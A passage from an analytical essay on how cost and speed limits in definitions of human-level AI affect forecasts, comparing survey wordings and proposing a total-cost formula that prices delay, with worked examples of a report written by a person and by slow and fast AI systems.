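Throughput is enough if the client knows what they will need five weeks in advance, as with a weekly review of published research. But if each report depends on the findings of the last, a chain of ten takes the person 70 days and the slow system 350, and running extra copies of the system doesn't shorten the wait. Whether the slow system can replace the person therefore depends on how the tasks are connected and how urgent each one is.

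People also have queues, so human latency, measured from the client's request, depends on how busy they are. A writer who already has three reports to finish will deliver a new one after 28 days instead of seven, and the slow system's time ratio for that client falls from 5 to 1.25.

### The trap in hourly rates

Suppose a slower, less efficient system costs $5 an hour to run, against the person's $100. It runs around the clock for 35 days, or 840 hours, so the report costs $4,200. That is $105 for each of the 40 human hours it replaces, so the cost ratio is 1.05, even though the system's hourly rate is one-twentieth of the person's.

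To convert an hourly price into a cost ratio, multiply by the right kind of time:

cost ratio = (machine's hourly price / person's hourly price) × (machine's running hours / person's working hours)

Here the machine's cost is 0.05 × 21, or 1.05 times the person's. Using the time ratio by mistake would give 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, and make the machine appear to cost a quarter as much as the person. The time ratio compares 35 days with seven, but the person is paid for only 40 of the 168 hours in those seven days, while the machine costs money every hour it runs.

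The error can also go the other way. A system that costs $1,000 an hour looks ten times as expensive as the person, but if it writes the report in two hours, the bill is $2,000 and the cost ratio is 0.5. Measuring the price per hour of human work replaced avoids both errors.

### Compute bills above salaries

In 2026, several executives said their companies were spending more on AI than on staff. Many of these stories trace back to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). In it, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". The article also reports that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget and that the head of the start-up Swan AI had boasted about the size of his AI bill.

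None of these is a cost ratio, because none compares the cost of doing the same task with AI and with people. Suppose an engineer who costs $224,000 a year uses $300,000 of AI and produces what five engineers would produce without it. The AI bill is higher than the engineer's pay, but the AI replaces four other engineers who would have cost $896,000, so the cost ratio is about 0.33. If the engineer produces no more than before, the $300,000 has bought nothing. Telling these cases apart requires measuring output as well as spending.

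The examples are also unusual. As Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* points out, Catanzaro's team helps build Nvidia's own AI models, so its use of computing doesn't represent an ordinary worker's. Swan AI, with a team of four, reportedly spent over $113,000 in a month. Uber's case shows that a budget was too small, not that AI costs more than people. According to Rogelberg, the company had used leaderboards to encourage staff to use AI coding tools, and its spending on them passed the year's budget by April. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. That is $18,000 a year, far less than a typical software engineer earns in the United States.

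Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, reports that the median software company spends $137 a year on AI per engineer, while the top 1% spend $89,000, or 40% of the cost of a senior engineer. Tunguz is a venture capitalist writing on his own blog, so these figures deserve some caution, but they suggest that AI bills above salaries were very rare in mid-2026. They don't measure whether the spending was good value.

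### Which person, at which wage

The denominator of the cost ratio is the price of hiring a person, and researchers choose that person in very different ways. GDPval uses median American wages from May 2024, although its experts averaged 14 years of experience and would probably charge more. Toloka took the cheapest acceptable bid. Erol and colleagues used the top of the price range for private tutors, to be confident that the person would answer correctly.

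The choice matters most when the AI works alone. If GDPval's experts really cost twice as much, the cost ratio for one unreviewed attempt by GPT-5 would halve, but the ratio for a reviewed attempt would stay at about 0.85 because the reviewer's pay would also double.

An expert's location can affect their price more than their experience does. Erol and colleagues estimated that an American expert would charge up to $20 to solve an AIME problem, and an Indian expert up to $4.55. A system that charges $10 per problem has a cost ratio of 0.5 against the first and 2.2 against the second. The cheapest qualified person in the world seems the right comparison for work that a client can send anywhere, but clearly not for work that needs a local licence or a local language.

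The person may also be using AI. Nearly a quarter of the human workflows that Wang and colleagues recorded involved at least one AI tool, and Toloka didn't tell its freelancers whether to use any. If AI lets the report writer finish in 20 hours and charge $2,000, the slow system's cost ratio doubles to 0.2 and the fast system's doubles to 6. A person with the latest tools gets harder to beat as the tools improve. An unaided person is a steadier baseline, but researchers may find it increasingly hard to hire people who work without AI.

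Finally, AI can change wages. Suppose the report writer loses clients to the $400 system and cuts their price from $4,000 to $350. The system's cost ratio rises from 0.1 to 1.14, although the system hasn't changed. Under a definition that uses current wages, the system would no longer count as working at human cost, because competition from it lowered that cost.

Wages can also rise when part of a job is automated. Thompson says that taxi drivers' pay fell when satellite navigation reduced the expertise they needed, but proofreaders' pay rose when software took over routine checks and left them with harder work. The proofreaders' higher wage is for different work, so using it to price the old task would make the software look cheaper relative to human labor than it is.

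A wage fixed at a stated date and adjusted for inflation is better for judging how far the technology has come. The current wage is better for predicting whether a firm will switch to AI, because the firm chooses between today's prices. The AI's price also needs a date, since it tends to fall from year to year.

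## Fixed limits on cost and time in forecasting questions

People who write forecasting questions often set limits on cost and time decades before anyone builds a system to judge by them. Published questions and definitions use at least six different limits. For the report that a person writes in 40 hours of work and delivers after 7 days for $4,000, each limit implies a maximum price and a maximum wait.

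| Limit in the definition | Highest price | Longest wait | Slow system ($400, 35 days) | Fast system ($12,000, 1 day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any | Passes | Passes |
| Cheaper than people | Just under $4,000 | Any | Passes | Fails |
| $25 an hour | $1,000 | Any | Passes | Fails |
| Roughly human cost | About $4,000 | Any | Passes | Fails |
| Up to 5 times human cost | $20,000 | Any | Passes | Passes |
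| No worse than people on cost or time | $4,000 | 7 days | Fails | Fails |

The slow system passes the first five tests because they set no limit on how long the work takes. This result depends on reading words like "better" and "outperform" as referring only to the quality of the work. If they also cover speed, the slow system fails more tests.

### No limit

Early surveys of experts didn't mention cost or speed. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll in which 67 computer scientists estimated how many years remained until "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe his poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report a larger one of their own from 2012 and 2013. Their respondents estimated when a machine would exist that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

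Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. The median was also 2040 among respondents who had attended conferences on AGI, but 2050 among those from the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The AI researcher Toby Walsh criticises this sample in a later survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), because only 29 of the 170 came from the most-cited group, while 72 came from the AGI conferences.

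The wording would still be a problem with a larger sample, because both the slow and the fast system pass, and so does a machine that costs ten billion dollars a year. Some respondents may have pictured such a machine, and others a service that an ordinary firm could afford. For example, 46% of the AGI group, but none of the most-cited group, thought that whole brain emulation (simulating a brain on a computer) could contribute most to reaching this goal. The first emulation could easily be slower and more expensive than a person. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so there is no sign that this difference affected the results.

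There is still a good case for setting no limit. An AI researcher may have an informed view of when a machine could practise law without knowing what computing will cost that year. The first such machine would also be important news whatever it cost. AI Impacts considers the at-any-cost meaning the relevant one for predicting how people will respond to human-level AI.

The drawback of leaving a cost or time limit out of the question is that respondents can each apply a different one without saying so.

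### Cheaper than people

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first of these surveys, justifies the definition on the grounds that machines doing every task more cost-effectively would have profound social consequences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 1,714 researchers forecast when machines would reach this point. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

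The slow system passes with a cost ratio of 0.1, and the fast one fails with a ratio of 3. The main advantage of this limit is that a cost ratio of 1 is the employer's break-even point. If quality and speed are equal, switching to the machine saves money below that ratio and loses money above it. This is true in every occupation and country, so nobody has to choose a number.

The word "every" makes the limit very strict. Suppose machines do 999 tasks for a tenth of what people cost, and one more task for 1% more than people cost. These machines would not count as high-level machine intelligence, even though the extra 1% would make almost no difference to the economy.

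Respondents also had to judge what is possible, because the survey's instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Nobody has to sell or even build the machine, so the cost limit applies to a hypothetical price, which is much harder to check than a real one.

It isn't clear whether "better" includes faster when a task can wait. If a report that arrives 28 days later can't be "better", the slow system fails.

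The survey's narrower questions suggest that "better" refers to quality alone. One of their 39 milestones is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and "as fast" would be redundant if "as well" already included speed. This is weak evidence, because respondents may not have read the wording so closely, and many never saw the laundry question.

A few other milestones require speed implicitly. They include a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, and a system beating the best players of StarCraft 2, a strategy game that doesn't pause while a player thinks. A telephone banking system must serve customers without annoying them more than human operators do, which probably rules out long silences. Some milestones limit how long a system can practise, but not how fast it must work afterwards. For example, one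 allows 20 minutes of play before the system must beat human novices at half of a set of Atari games. Most of the others, such as writing a bestselling novel or proving a publishable theorem, have no time limit.

None of the 39 milestones has a price limit. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a milestone as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". A rich laboratory can afford a system that costs far more than a person, so the fast system would meet a milestone for writing reports. The survey therefore applies something close to an any-cost standard to single tasks and a human-cost standard to all tasks together. Respondents expected most of the single tasks to be feasible within ten years. Part of the gap between those dates and 2047 could be the time it takes for prices to fall, so putting them on the same timeline could mislead.

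### A cap in dollars

In 2022, the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for work that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, put the probability of AGI at 20% by January 2043 and 60% by January 2100. An analysis that moved the 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. FTX went bankrupt while the competition was open, and Beckstead later wrote that the Fund was very unlikely to pay.

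Beckstead explained what he meant by AGI by describing a world in which, for any person who can do any job, some computer program "can do the same job for $25/hr or less". If this means the hours the person would have worked, the 40-hour report can cost at most $1,000. The slow system meets that limit at $10 per human hour, but the fast one exceeds it at $300.

One clear advantage of a dollar cap over a cost ratio is that a system can't fail the cap just because competition has lowered wages.

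The disadvantage of a fixed limit of $25 an hour is that wages differ between jobs. A system that writes the report for $2,000 costs half as much as the person, but it fails because that is $50 an hour. In a job that pays $10 an hour, a system that costs $20 an hour passes even though it costs twice as much as the worker.

Inflation also makes the cap stricter every year unless someone adjusts it. At 2% annual inflation, $25 would be worth about $16.50 in 2022 dollars by 2043, and a little over $5 by 2100.

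The word "hour" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an hour of the machine's running time or an hour of the human work it replaces. The earlier system costs $5 per hour to run but $105 per human hour replaced, so it meets the cost limit only under the first meaning.

Beckstead allowed exceptions to the cap. He would also count AI systems that power a "comparably profound transformation", even if they can't replace people in every job. AI that automates scientific research would probably qualify, and human extinction caused by AI would qualify automatically. So the fast system, which costs $300 an hour, fails the $25 test but could still count as AGI if its quick work transformed the economy at that price. Others, including Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, have taken the number more literally. They made a cost below $25 an hour one of the conditions in their estimate for 2043.

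### Roughly human cost

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran a successor to the competition in 2023. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) kept the question of whether AGI would be developed by January 1, 2043, but changed the definition of AGI to "something like" AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less".

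"Quickly" describes the training, not the work, so a system that learns to write reports in a weekend and then spends 35 days on each one meets this condition. The slow system therefore passes, while the fast system fails unless "roughly human" includes three times the human cost. The phrase presumably covers a cost ratio of 1.1, but it is unclear whether it covers 1.5.

This vagueness is useful because cost ratios are seldom precise enough for a sharp limit. Toloka's Tendem service, for example, is cheaper than freelancers by median price but not by average price, so whether it passes a limit of exactly 1 depends on which statistic is used. By either measure, its price is arguably "roughly human cost". But "roughly" leaves room for dispute between people who have bet money on the answer.

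The training condition limits the time and money needed for set-up, which the other definitions leave out. It excludes a system that does every job cheaply once trained but needs ten years and a billion dollars to learn each one. However, the definition doesn't put numbers on "quickly" or "affordably".

The tasks a definition covers can also require speed. "Strategically valuable" work presumably includes urgent military work. A system with a time ratio of 5 on every task could therefore pass on the report but fail the definition overall because it is too slow for urgent work.

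Both competitions used the same date, but their probabilities describe different events. If AI could do all work for 60% of what people cost, it would meet Open Philanthropy's cost limit. But automating a job that pays $100 an hour would cost $60 an hour, well above the Future Fund's cap.

Both organisers also treated their cost limits as a proxy for something else. Beckstead cared about the scale of the transformation. Schukraft and Favaloro wrote that they were really interested in the potential existential threat from advanced AI, and welcomed essays about related concepts such as transformative AI. That flexibility makes sense for an essay competition with human judges, but it would not work for a question that someone has to score mechanically.

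### Up to five times human cost

The fast system passes only one test that limits cost at all. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who are people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

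1. It can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
2. It has an "inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

A client might well pay more than the normal human price for such a system, because the first condition requires better work than nine in ten professionals produce, and in many fields people that good charge several times the typical rate. A tolerance also keeps the definition from excluding an extremely capable system just because it launched at twice the price of a person.

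"Outperform" has the same ambiguity as "better". Professionals at the 90th percentile are probably quick as well as good, and an employer assessing them would count both. If "outperform" includes speed, the slow system fails and the fast one still passes, which is the reverse of the result under the three stricter cost limits.

Further uncertainties lie in the second condition:

- "Equivalent human labor" could mean a typical professional or one at the 90th percentile. If the better professional charges twice as much, the limit is ten times the typical person's price.
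- The definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level but doesn't fix human pay, so the fast system would no longer pass if competition from AI halved the report writer's price.
- "Inference cost" leaves out human review, which can cost far more than running the model, as it did for GPT-5 in OpenAI's GDPval study.

A footnote to the same post instead describes the event as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This description sets a higher standard of quality and no limit on cost.

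Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated the year this would happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' median probabilities gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate, since the medians may come from different people.

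The question is also settled by a vote of the panelists on whether AGI exists. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, likes numerical questions about concrete events because they discourage experts from getting "lost in a vague story". The five-times limit is concrete, but some panelists may vote yes for a system that costs eight times as much as a person, because they have forgotten the limit or don't care about it, and a forecast of the vote has to allow for that.

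### No worse on cost or time

A superforecaster's definition published in the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily requires the AI to do the work without costing more or taking longer than people. This excludes both systems that are cheaper but slower than people and systems that are faster but more expensive.

If a machine passes this test, it is hard to dispute that it is human-level, because the client gives up nothing by choosing it. This is the safest of the six limits for anyone who wants to avoid announcing human-level AI too early.

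A test this safe also rejects machines that almost everyone would use. Suppose a person writes the report for $4,000 in 7 days, and a system writes it for $40 in 8 days. The system fails because it takes one day longer, although hardly any client would pay another $3,960 to save that day, and nobody would call a human writer subhuman for taking 8 days. The test gives the same result for a system that costs 50 times as much as a person and takes a year.

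A looser time limit, such as twice the human time, would let the $40 system qualify, but systems slightly slower than that limit would still fail.

### Just inside and just outside a limit

The post that reports LEAP's results gives no reason for setting the limit at five rather than four or ten. The choice doesn't affect the fast system, because its cost ratio of 3 is below all three limits.

OpenAI's o3 preview is a closer case, with a cost ratio of about 5.2 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in its lighter configuration. It wasn't commercially available and could do far less than the definition requires, but on cost alone it would narrowly exceed a limit of five and meet a limit of ten. The prices behind that ratio are rough, so its uncertainty is much larger than the 0.2 by which it exceeds five.

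Forecasters can reasonably ignore the choice of multiple only if they expect prices to fall rapidly. Suppose the cost of doing a job with AI halves every year. Tightening the limit from five to four then delays the date by about four months, and loosening it to ten brings the date forward by a year. Even tightening it from five to one adds only about 2.3 years, which is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' quartiles. If the cost halves only once a decade, the same changes shift the date by about 3, 10 and 23 years.

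The stranger results come from ignoring time. Consider two systems that write the same report as the person:

| | Price | Delivery | Cost ratio | Time ratio | LEAP's cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | $24,000 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 6 | 0.01 | Fails |
| 100 times slower | $19,600 | 700 days | 4.9 | 100 | Passes |

The first system is expensive but could be worth the price to a company facing a takeover bid or a government facing an epidemic. The second costs nearly five times as much as a person and takes almost two years to do a one-week job, so it's hard to think of anyone who would use it. A limit on cost alone accepts the second and rejects the first. Panelists could exclude the second system by reading "outperform" to include speed, but nothing in the wording lets them admit the first.

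Every limit excludes some near misses, and that alone isn't a reason to abandon limits. But this limit doesn't account for delivery time, which the client cares about. Raising it from five to six would admit the system that delivers in under two hours, but also more systems that take two years.

Averages raise a similar problem. Suppose a system costs a tenth as much as people on 95% of work, measured by what people charge for it, and 20 times as much on the other 5%. Overall, it costs about 1.1 times as much as people (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20). It meets LEAP's limit if the comparison covers all work together, but not if every task has to meet the limit. LEAP exempts a tenth of the tasks in each occupation from its condition on performance, but doesn't specify whether the same exemption applies to its condition on cost.

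### How far wording moves the dates

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that respondents are very sensitive to details of wording like these, though not always in a sensible way. The surveys asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and called this "full automation of labor".

| Survey year | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
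|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. A gap of around 70 years or more is therefore hard to justify by any real difference between the two events.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why answers to the two questions differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have associated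 occupations more with physical work, or ignored the instruction to think about feasibility instead of adoption.

The gap shows that wording can change answers by decades. But both questions include the phrase "better and more cheaply", so the gap is not evidence that the wording about cost has this effect.

The same definition can produce very different dates depending on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for given years. For machines that can do every task, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Any comparison of two definitions has to use the same method for both, or readers could mistake the effect of the method for a difference in meaning.

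Some effects of question wording on forecasts are reasonable. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about automating the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of those tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it would be able to do 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore adds 25 years, which makes sense if the hardest tasks take longest to automate. This makes the effect of a cost limit harder to isolate, because definitions that differ on cost often also differ on the share of tasks AI must be able to do.

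The closest thing to a test of the cost limit has this problem. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 using two definitions. New respondents estimated when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task", with no mention of cost. Another 49 people, who had taken part in the 2016 survey, got the old definition, which included "every task" and "more cheaply".

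The new respondents' forecast reached 50% in 2060, and the returning respondents' reached it in 2076. The requirement that machines be cheaper may not explain the whole 16-year gap, because the returning respondents' definition also covers more tasks and the two groups were recruited in different years. The returning group was also small. Its forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076 since 2016 with the definition unchanged, and even that shift was not statistically significant.

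Another comparison from the same paper points the other way. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed all the 2016 answers with their own method and got 2058 under the old definition. In 2019 they got 2060 from a definition with no cost limit and lower coverage, although both changes should have made the target easier to reach. Researchers may have become more pessimistic in the meantime, or few of them may have thought about cost under either definition. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

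None of these surveys varied only the wording about cost or only the wording about speed. In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly give respondents one of four versions of the same question: with no limit, a cost limit, a time limit, or both. They would keep everything else the same, including the share of tasks, the standard of quality and the method of asking for dates. If all four groups gave similar dates, respondents might expect cost and speed to stop mattering soon after machines gain the skills, or they might have skipped over the limits when reading the question. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by then asking respondents whether the $12,000 report that arrives in a day meets the definition they were given.

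## Putting a price on delay

Fixed limits give odd results because they judge the price and the wait separately. An alternative is to convert the wait into money, add it to the bill and compare the totals:

total cost = bill + v × days until delivery

Here v is the price of delay, the amount a client would pay to get the result one day sooner. METR notes that comparing human and AI spending requires a common unit such as dollars, and v converts days into dollars. The table applies the formula to the report for three clients with different values of v and shows the best choice for each in bold.

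| | Total cost | v = $50 | v = $500 | v = $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4,000 + 7v | $4,350 | **$7,500** | $25,000 |
| Slow system | 400 + 35v | **$2,150** | $17,900 | $105,400 |
| Fast system | 12,000 + v | $12,050 | $12,500 | **$15,000** |

The slow system saves $3,600 and adds 28 days, so it beats the person if v is below 3,600/28, or about $129 a day. The fast system costs $8,000 more and saves six days, so it beats the person if v is above 8,000/6, or about $1,333 a day. If v is between those two values, the person is the best choice.

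The formula also handles the cases where fixed limits gave the wrong answer. The $40 report that arrives a day after the person's is better for any client whose v is below $3,960 a day. The $24,000 report that arrives in under two hours is better than the person's if v is above roughly $2,900 a day. The $19,600 report that takes 700 days is worse at every v, because it costs more and arrives later.

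Two of the fixed limits are special cases. Requiring AI to be cheaper than people, with no time limit, amounts to setting v to zero. Requiring AI to be no worse than people on either cost or time means it must match or beat them at every v.

### The gap in which the person wins

For a client with a v of $500, the total cost is $5,000 higher with the fast system than with the person, and $10,400 higher with the slow one. So access to both systems doesn't help this client.

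That matters for definitions that cover every task and allow a different machine to do each one. A cheap, slow machine and a fast, costly one cannot together replace a person. They can serve the patient clients and the urgent ones, but many clients want the report next week at a moderate price, which only the person offers.

Splitting the work between the two systems doesn't make them competitive with the person either. A client ordering many reports could average a seven-day wait by sending about 82% of them to the fast system and the rest to the slow one, but the average price per report would be about $9,950, or 2.5 times what the person charges.

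If the slow system stays the same, the person remains the best choice for some clients until the fast system's price falls to about $4,770. At that price, the fast system still costs 19% more than the person, and the slow one takes five times as long. Neither system would pass a test that requires it to match or beat the person on both cost and time, but no client would have a reason to hire the person.

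### The same formula in road building

Highway departments add the cost of delay to each bid when they choose contractors. In an example from *A+B bidding*, a guide from Washington State's transport department, each day of roadworks costs road users $12,000, so the department adds $12,000 to a bid for every working day the contractor needs.

| Contractor | Bid | Days | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
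| A | $4,300,000 | 130 | $5,860,000 |
| B | $4,900,000 | 110 | $6,220,000 |
| C | $4,450,000 | 115 | $5,830,000 |

Contractor C wins, although A is cheaper and B is faster. C is in the same position as the person who writes the report. It would win at any price of delay between $10,000 and $90,000 a day, but $12,000 is close to the bottom of that range, so a slightly lower estimate of the harm to drivers would have given A the contract.

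WSDOT uses the method because, when only the bid price counts, a contractor who knows a faster but slightly costlier way to do the work can't use it and stay competitive. A definition of human-level AI that limits only cost likewise gives no credit for speed.

### Published models that price waiting

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a similar formula to help a business choose a language model for a particular use. They score each answer as follows:

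reward = −(C + λ<sub>L</sub> × L + λ<sub>E</sub> × E)

C is the cost of producing the answer and L is the latency. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. One λ term is what the user would pay to get the answer one second sooner, and the other is what they would pay to avoid one error. The best model is the one with the highest average reward.

If quality is equal, the error term is the same for everyone, so it cancels and leaves the total-cost formula. If quality differs, the term converts the difference into dollars. Suppose the slow system's reports contain a serious mistake 10 percentage points more often than the person's, and each mistake costs the client $10,000. That adds $1,000 to the slow system's expected total cost and lowers its break-even point from $129 a day to about $93 a day.

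Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They made far fewer errors than the others but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. If waiting is free, the reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than $0.20 according to the paper's detailed results, or $0.01 according to its abstract. If waiting costs up to $5 a minute, they are generally better only when an error costs more than about $10. The inconsistency between the abstract and the results makes the exact thresholds doubtful, but putting a price on delay clearly changes which model is best.

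Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, have a different purpose, which is to predict whether people keep using an AI tool after the novelty wears off. In their model, the net benefit of using an agent for a task is:

chance of success × value of success − chance of failure × cost of failure − price of time × time taken − cost of interruptions

The time taken includes human oversight. In the model, people eventually adopt the agent for a task if it gives them a larger net benefit than their current method. The formula leaves out the price of using the agent. If the report's two AI systems were equally reliable and equally easy to use, the faster one would always show the larger net benefit, even at a million dollars a report. A forecaster would have to add the price before using the model to compare them. The paper also relies partly on synthetic data, so its formula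 is more useful than its estimates.

*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real freelance jobs, weighs success rates against costs to compare AI working alone, AI with human feedback and people working alone, but it doesn't put a price on time. AI alone has the highest expected net value on low-value tasks because it costs so little. People working alone are best on the most valuable tasks, where reliability matters most, and AI with human feedback is best on tasks in between. These break-even points depend on what a task is worth, while the report's depend on how long it can wait.

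### Clients differ in what a day is worth

The price of delay varies widely. Zellinger and Thomson suggest it might be $1 a minute for medical note-taking, which matches a wage of $60 an hour. *Observed rates of surgical instrument errors point to visualization tasks*, a study of delays in surgery, puts the cost of a lost minute in an operating room at $153. At that rate, nine minutes cost more than a whole day does at the fast report's break-even point. At the other extreme, a historian whose book is due in three years may pay nothing to get a report a month sooner.

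A forecast therefore needs a distribution of v, because the average can mislead. Suppose half of the report writer's clients have a v of $20 a day, 40% have a v of $300 and the remaining 10% have a v of $5,000. The slow system is best for the first group and the fast system for the last, so a machine is the better buy for 60% of clients. A forecast that used only the average, $630 a day, would pick the person for all of them, because $630 falls in the gap.

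Zellinger and Thomson suggest treating an uncertain price as a random variable and averaging the reward over its possible values. They also recommend tables that show the best model at each price, because the same model is often best over a wide range. Similarly, the person is the best choice for the report when v is between $129 and $1,333 a day, so a client somewhere in the middle needs only a rough idea of v.

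Clients may not know their v, but they can estimate it. If an employee who earns $100 an hour sits idle for eight hours a day until the report arrives, each day of waiting costs at least $800. Rush fees and the premiums that AI companies charge for faster service provide other estimates. Highway departments estimate what delay costs drivers. *Innovative Contracting*, older guidance on road contracts, recommends against using this method routinely and suggests that delay should cost at least $3,000 a day to justify paying for speed. For many tasks, v may likewise be too small to matter, and comparing bills is enough.

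### Deadlines and work that can wait

The formula assumes that every day of waiting costs the same, which is often false. A client who needs the report for a board meeting in ten days loses nothing if it arrives on day nine but nearly everything if it arrives on day eleven. The person is the best choice here, because the slow system would finish after the meeting and the fast one costs $8,000 more for no benefit. The same is true for any deadline from 7 to 34 days away, while the slow system is best for later deadlines. If the deadline is less than a week away, only the fast system can meet it, and it is worth buying only if the client values the report at more than $12,000.

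Waiting may also add no cost while there is other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies AI agents that can do other work while they wait for a busy person to answer their questions. Its delay cost is w × max{x, t}, where w is the price of each period of delay, x is the time the other work takes and t is when the answer arrives. An answer that arrives before the other work is finished therefore adds no delay cost.

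Suppose the client needs both the report and a set of survey results that will take 20 days. The client has to wait until day 20 anyway, so getting the report sooner is worth nothing, and the fast system never beats the person. The slow system causes 15 days of extra delay instead of 28, so its break-even point rises from $129 a day to $240.

Using a constant v can even miss an option that some clients would choose. If the person charged $10,500, they would still be cheaper than the fast system and quicker than the slow one, but at every v one of the two machines would have a lower total. The client with a board meeting in ten days would still choose the person, who meets the deadline for $1,500 less than the fast system. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that weighted sums can miss options like this, but they don't consider it a major concern for language models, partly because a business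 can mix two models and get results in between. Mixing works for a business with thousands of queries, but not for a client who needs one report by a certain date.

The solution is to replace v × days with a schedule that gives the loss for each possible delivery date. The client then chooses the option with the lowest sum of bill and loss, as before. This handles deadlines and idle time correctly, but whoever writes a forecasting question has to collect a schedule for each task instead of a single number.

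### Delays that money can't remove

Some delays are the same whoever does the work. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, a successful drug takes about 10.5 years to get from its first human trials to approval, including 1.3 years for the regulatory process. An AI system that writes one of the documents in a day instead of a week can shorten the 10.5 years by less than 0.2%.

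The formula handles this case better than a time ratio for the whole project, which would be almost exactly 1. The trials and the regulator add the same number of days to every option, so the break-even points don't change. If approval can't happen until the document is ready, each day saved brings sales forward by a day, and the fast system could be well worth its price, but if the document would have to wait for a trial to end anyway, the days saved are worth nothing.

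Some late results are useless at any price, such as a decision to brake that comes after the collision. Even where people can put a price on waiting, the price depends on what they can afford. A poor patient may offer less than a rich one for an earlier diagnosis, although the delay is just as dangerous for both. In such cases it is better to set a strict time limit and compare costs only among the workers and systems that meet it. WSDOT likewise states the time allowed when traffic restrictions leave only one way to do the job.

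### What a single total hides

At a v of about $341, the slow and fast systems have the same total cost of roughly $12,340, although the fast system's price is 30 times as high and it works 35 times as fast. The total alone doesn't show which system is which, and that matters to anyone with a different v.

A more informative summary would give each system's break-even value of v and whether the system is better than the person above or below it. The slow system is better when v is below $129 a day, and the fast one is better when v is above $1,333 a day. Clients can compare these figures with their own v.

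The same calculation works for real services. Toloka's hybrid AI and human service, described in *Tendem*, cost an average of $21.20 more per task than freelancers, but the average time from posting a task to receiving the result was 25.7 hours, against 52.7 for freelancers. The extra cost is therefore worthwhile if the price of delay is above about 79 cents an hour, or $19 a day. The service's median cost was lower than the freelancers', and so was its median time, at 16.4 hours against 35, so by median it would be the better buy at any price of delay. These comparisons ignore differences in quality, and the times varied widely from task to task.

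### A question about the share of paid work

Because v differs between tasks, a forecasting question could ask what share of paid work AI is the better buy for:

share = pay for tasks on which an AI is the better buy / pay for all tasks

An AI is the better buy for a task if its work is at least as good as the person's and its total cost is lower at that task's v. For the clients described earlier, an AI is the better buy for 50% of the work if only the slow system is available, 10% if only the fast one is, and 60% if both are. The other 40%, where v is $300, stays with the person until the fast system's price drops below $5,800.

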